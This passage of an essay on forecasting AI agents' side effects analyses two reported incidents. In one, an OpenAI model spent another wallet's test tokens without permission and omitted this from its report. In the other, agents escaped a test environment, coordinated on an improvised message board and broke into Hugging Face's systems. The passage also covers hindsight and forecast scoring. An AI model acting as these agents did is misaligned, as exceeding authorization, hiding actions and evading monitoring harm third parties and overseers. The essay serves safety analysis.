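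On June 26, an internal OpenAI model was being trained on a coding task. It had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and put some small programs on a test network, where developers try things out before using real money. This requires a fee in test tokens, which have no market value. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI had given the model neither a wallet containing tokens nor permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

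The model first tried and failed to get free test tokens. It then checked 362 addresses for a wallet it could use and paid the fee with somebody else's tokens. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was ethical, then dismissed the concern because the tokens were worthless and seemed abandoned. It reported the task as complete and didn't mention whose tokens it had spent.

The terminal goal was the working prototype, the subgoal was getting tokens, and the side effect was the unauthorized spending. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that OpenAI found out 91 days later, on September 25, after expanding its internal monitoring that month.

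The forecaster would have found the subgoal in a few minutes by working backwards from the endpoint. The programs require a fee paid in tokens, and the agent has none. Asking what the agent would do if it couldn't get free tokens leads to a forecast such as "the agent will use tokens or an account that nobody gave it". The forecaster could have raised the probability of that outcome as soon as the attempts to get free tokens failed.

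He would probably not have predicted which wallet the agent would use, or that it would consider the ethical problem and then dismiss it. The agent's reasoning supports Soto's case for putting the decision outside the agent, because the agent decided for itself whether it could go ahead, without consulting the wallet's owner.

The omission from the final report deserves a separate forecast. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says that the agent hid what it had done, but quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent "did not disclose" it. An agent can leave something out to conceal it or because it considers it unimportant. "The final report will not mention the source of the tokens" is a better forecast than "the agent will hide the source of the tokens", because anyone can check it without determining the motive.

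The two definitions of a side effect also give different results in this case. The impact was tiny because the tokens were worthless, so a forecaster who looked only for large changes would have missed it, but it clearly crossed the authorization boundary. With the same reasoning on the real network, the agent might at least have hesitated because the money had value, so the incident is only limited evidence of what it would do there.

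### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent had to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to parts of its live systems, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

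Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, though their reasoning shows they recognized it was outside their task.

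The terminal goal was to pass the test. The investigators judged that the subgoal behind the attack was mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The side effects were the unauthorized communication and the break-in.

OpenAI's report gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with a blocked task tries to reach the internet and fails |
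| By May 26 | Agents are exchanging messages and have reached the internet, and an internal team notices some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
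| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face and begins containment |

Discovery therefore came eight days after the break-in began and 11 days after the agents got out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on July 16. The first signs of similar behaviour had appeared more than two months earlier.

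Several steps of the method point to this kind of event. Asking what an agent would do if every permitted route failed suggests that it would cheat, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the agents' belief that some tasks were impossible appears to have motivated them. Asking what could stop an agent from succeeding points to the scorer, much as it pointed to the camera in Armstrong's grid. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also provides precedents, counting more than 100 solutions that METR had judged to be cheating. On July 7, a forecaster with the May and June records could reasonably have given a high probability that agents would try to cheat the scorer, and a substantial probability that they would communicate and reach the internet.

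The forecaster is unlikely to have named Hugging Face as the target of the break-in, and might well have got the motive wrong. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the required proof for any of their tasks. They kept working on the scorer because they believed it would read their logs and disqualify anyone who had obtained the proof in the wrong way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Someone who thought the agents only wanted the answers would have predicted that they would stop once they could produce the proof. Their false belief made the side effects much worse, and a forecaster could have learned of it only from their messages or reasoning.

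Forecasting each agent's behavior separately would also have failed to predict how many agents would attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. One agent had started a message board that all the others could join, so the attackers' decisions weren't independent. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such a board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. For large groups of agents, the forecaster should therefore consider what a single unusual agent would make possible for the rest.

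The investigators' account is limited because they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI also notes that it had switched off safeguards for these tests and that much of the activity came from a research model it never meant to release. Such behaviour could be much more or less common in ordinary products.

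### Hindsight

Now that we know agents attacked Hugging Face, every entry in the table before July 11 looks like a step towards the attack. The title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, and the staff who handled the alert on June 27 traced it to agents that were using a message board and moving through the network. But they couldn't have known that agents would attack another company two weeks later. To judge their decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had not been followed by a serious incident. If 1 in 200 such alerts precedes a serious incident, letting a test continue will usually turn out well, but it may still be the wrong decision given the possible damage.

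OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Some staff had seen agents using a message board in May and again in June, but according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents hadn't grasped the board's existence or importance in early July. This is a more useful lesson for a forecaster than the alert itself, because an observation can't change a forecast if it never reaches the person making it.

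The claim that working backwards would have "foreseen" both incidents is open to the same objection, because this report includes them only because they happened. The method might also predict many thefts and break-ins that never occur. A fairer check would take the records of the token task up to the moment when the free tokens failed, mix them with records of similar tasks that ended harmlessly, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to use the method to estimate how likely each task was to end in harm. If they gave 60% to the token task and 55% to the harmless ones, the method would be of little use.

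OpenAI has also turned past failures into tests for new models, and it reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This helps prevent known kinds of failure, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted those failures.

### Scoring the forecasts

The only reliable protection against hindsight is to write the forecast down beforehand, with the time and the exact event, and score it later, for example with the Brier score introduced at the start. Suppose the storage agent runs on five accounts. Before each run, the forecaster gives a 50% probability that both safeguards will be lost. After the agent's first step, he raises this to 90% if it opened the replication settings and lowers it to 10% if it didn't.

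| Run | Both lost? | Score before the run | Revised forecast | Score of the revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.25 | 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 2 | No | 0.25 | 10% | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4 | No | 0.25 | 90% | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 5 | No | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.25 | | 0.17 |

Lower scores are better, so revising the forecast helped, even though run 4 accounts for nearly all of the remaining error. With the more cautious multiplier, which gives 75% after the replication settings and 12.5% otherwise, the forecaster's average score would have been about 0.13.

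He should also compare his score with the score from a simple base rate. A forecast of 20% for every run would have scored 0.16, slightly better than his 0.17. But 20% is the rate observed in these five runs, and nobody knew that rate beforehand. If earlier tests had given a rate of 4%, forecasting 4% every time would have scored about 0.19. Five runs are far too few to tell which method is better, since a different result in run 4 alone would have lowered the revised forecasts' score to 0.01.

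For rare side effects, a good score can be nearly meaningless. If one run in 1,000 loses data, someone who always predicts 0% has an average score of 0.001 and never gives a warning. Forecasters should therefore also check whether they gave higher probabilities to the runs that went wrong than to the rest.

The timing of a forecast also matters. A forecast of 99% made while the agent is deleting the last snapshot will score very well but come too late to be useful. The forecaster can record a probability at fixed points, such as before the run, after the first step and just before the first change that can't be undone, and compare only forecasts made at the same point.

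Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to score. If the company sees the 90% forecast and stops the agent, both safeguards survive, and counting the outcome as "no" would give the forecaster a penalty of 0.81 for a warning that may have saved the backups. He can instead run a copy of the agent from the same point in a replica of the account and score the forecast against what the copy does.
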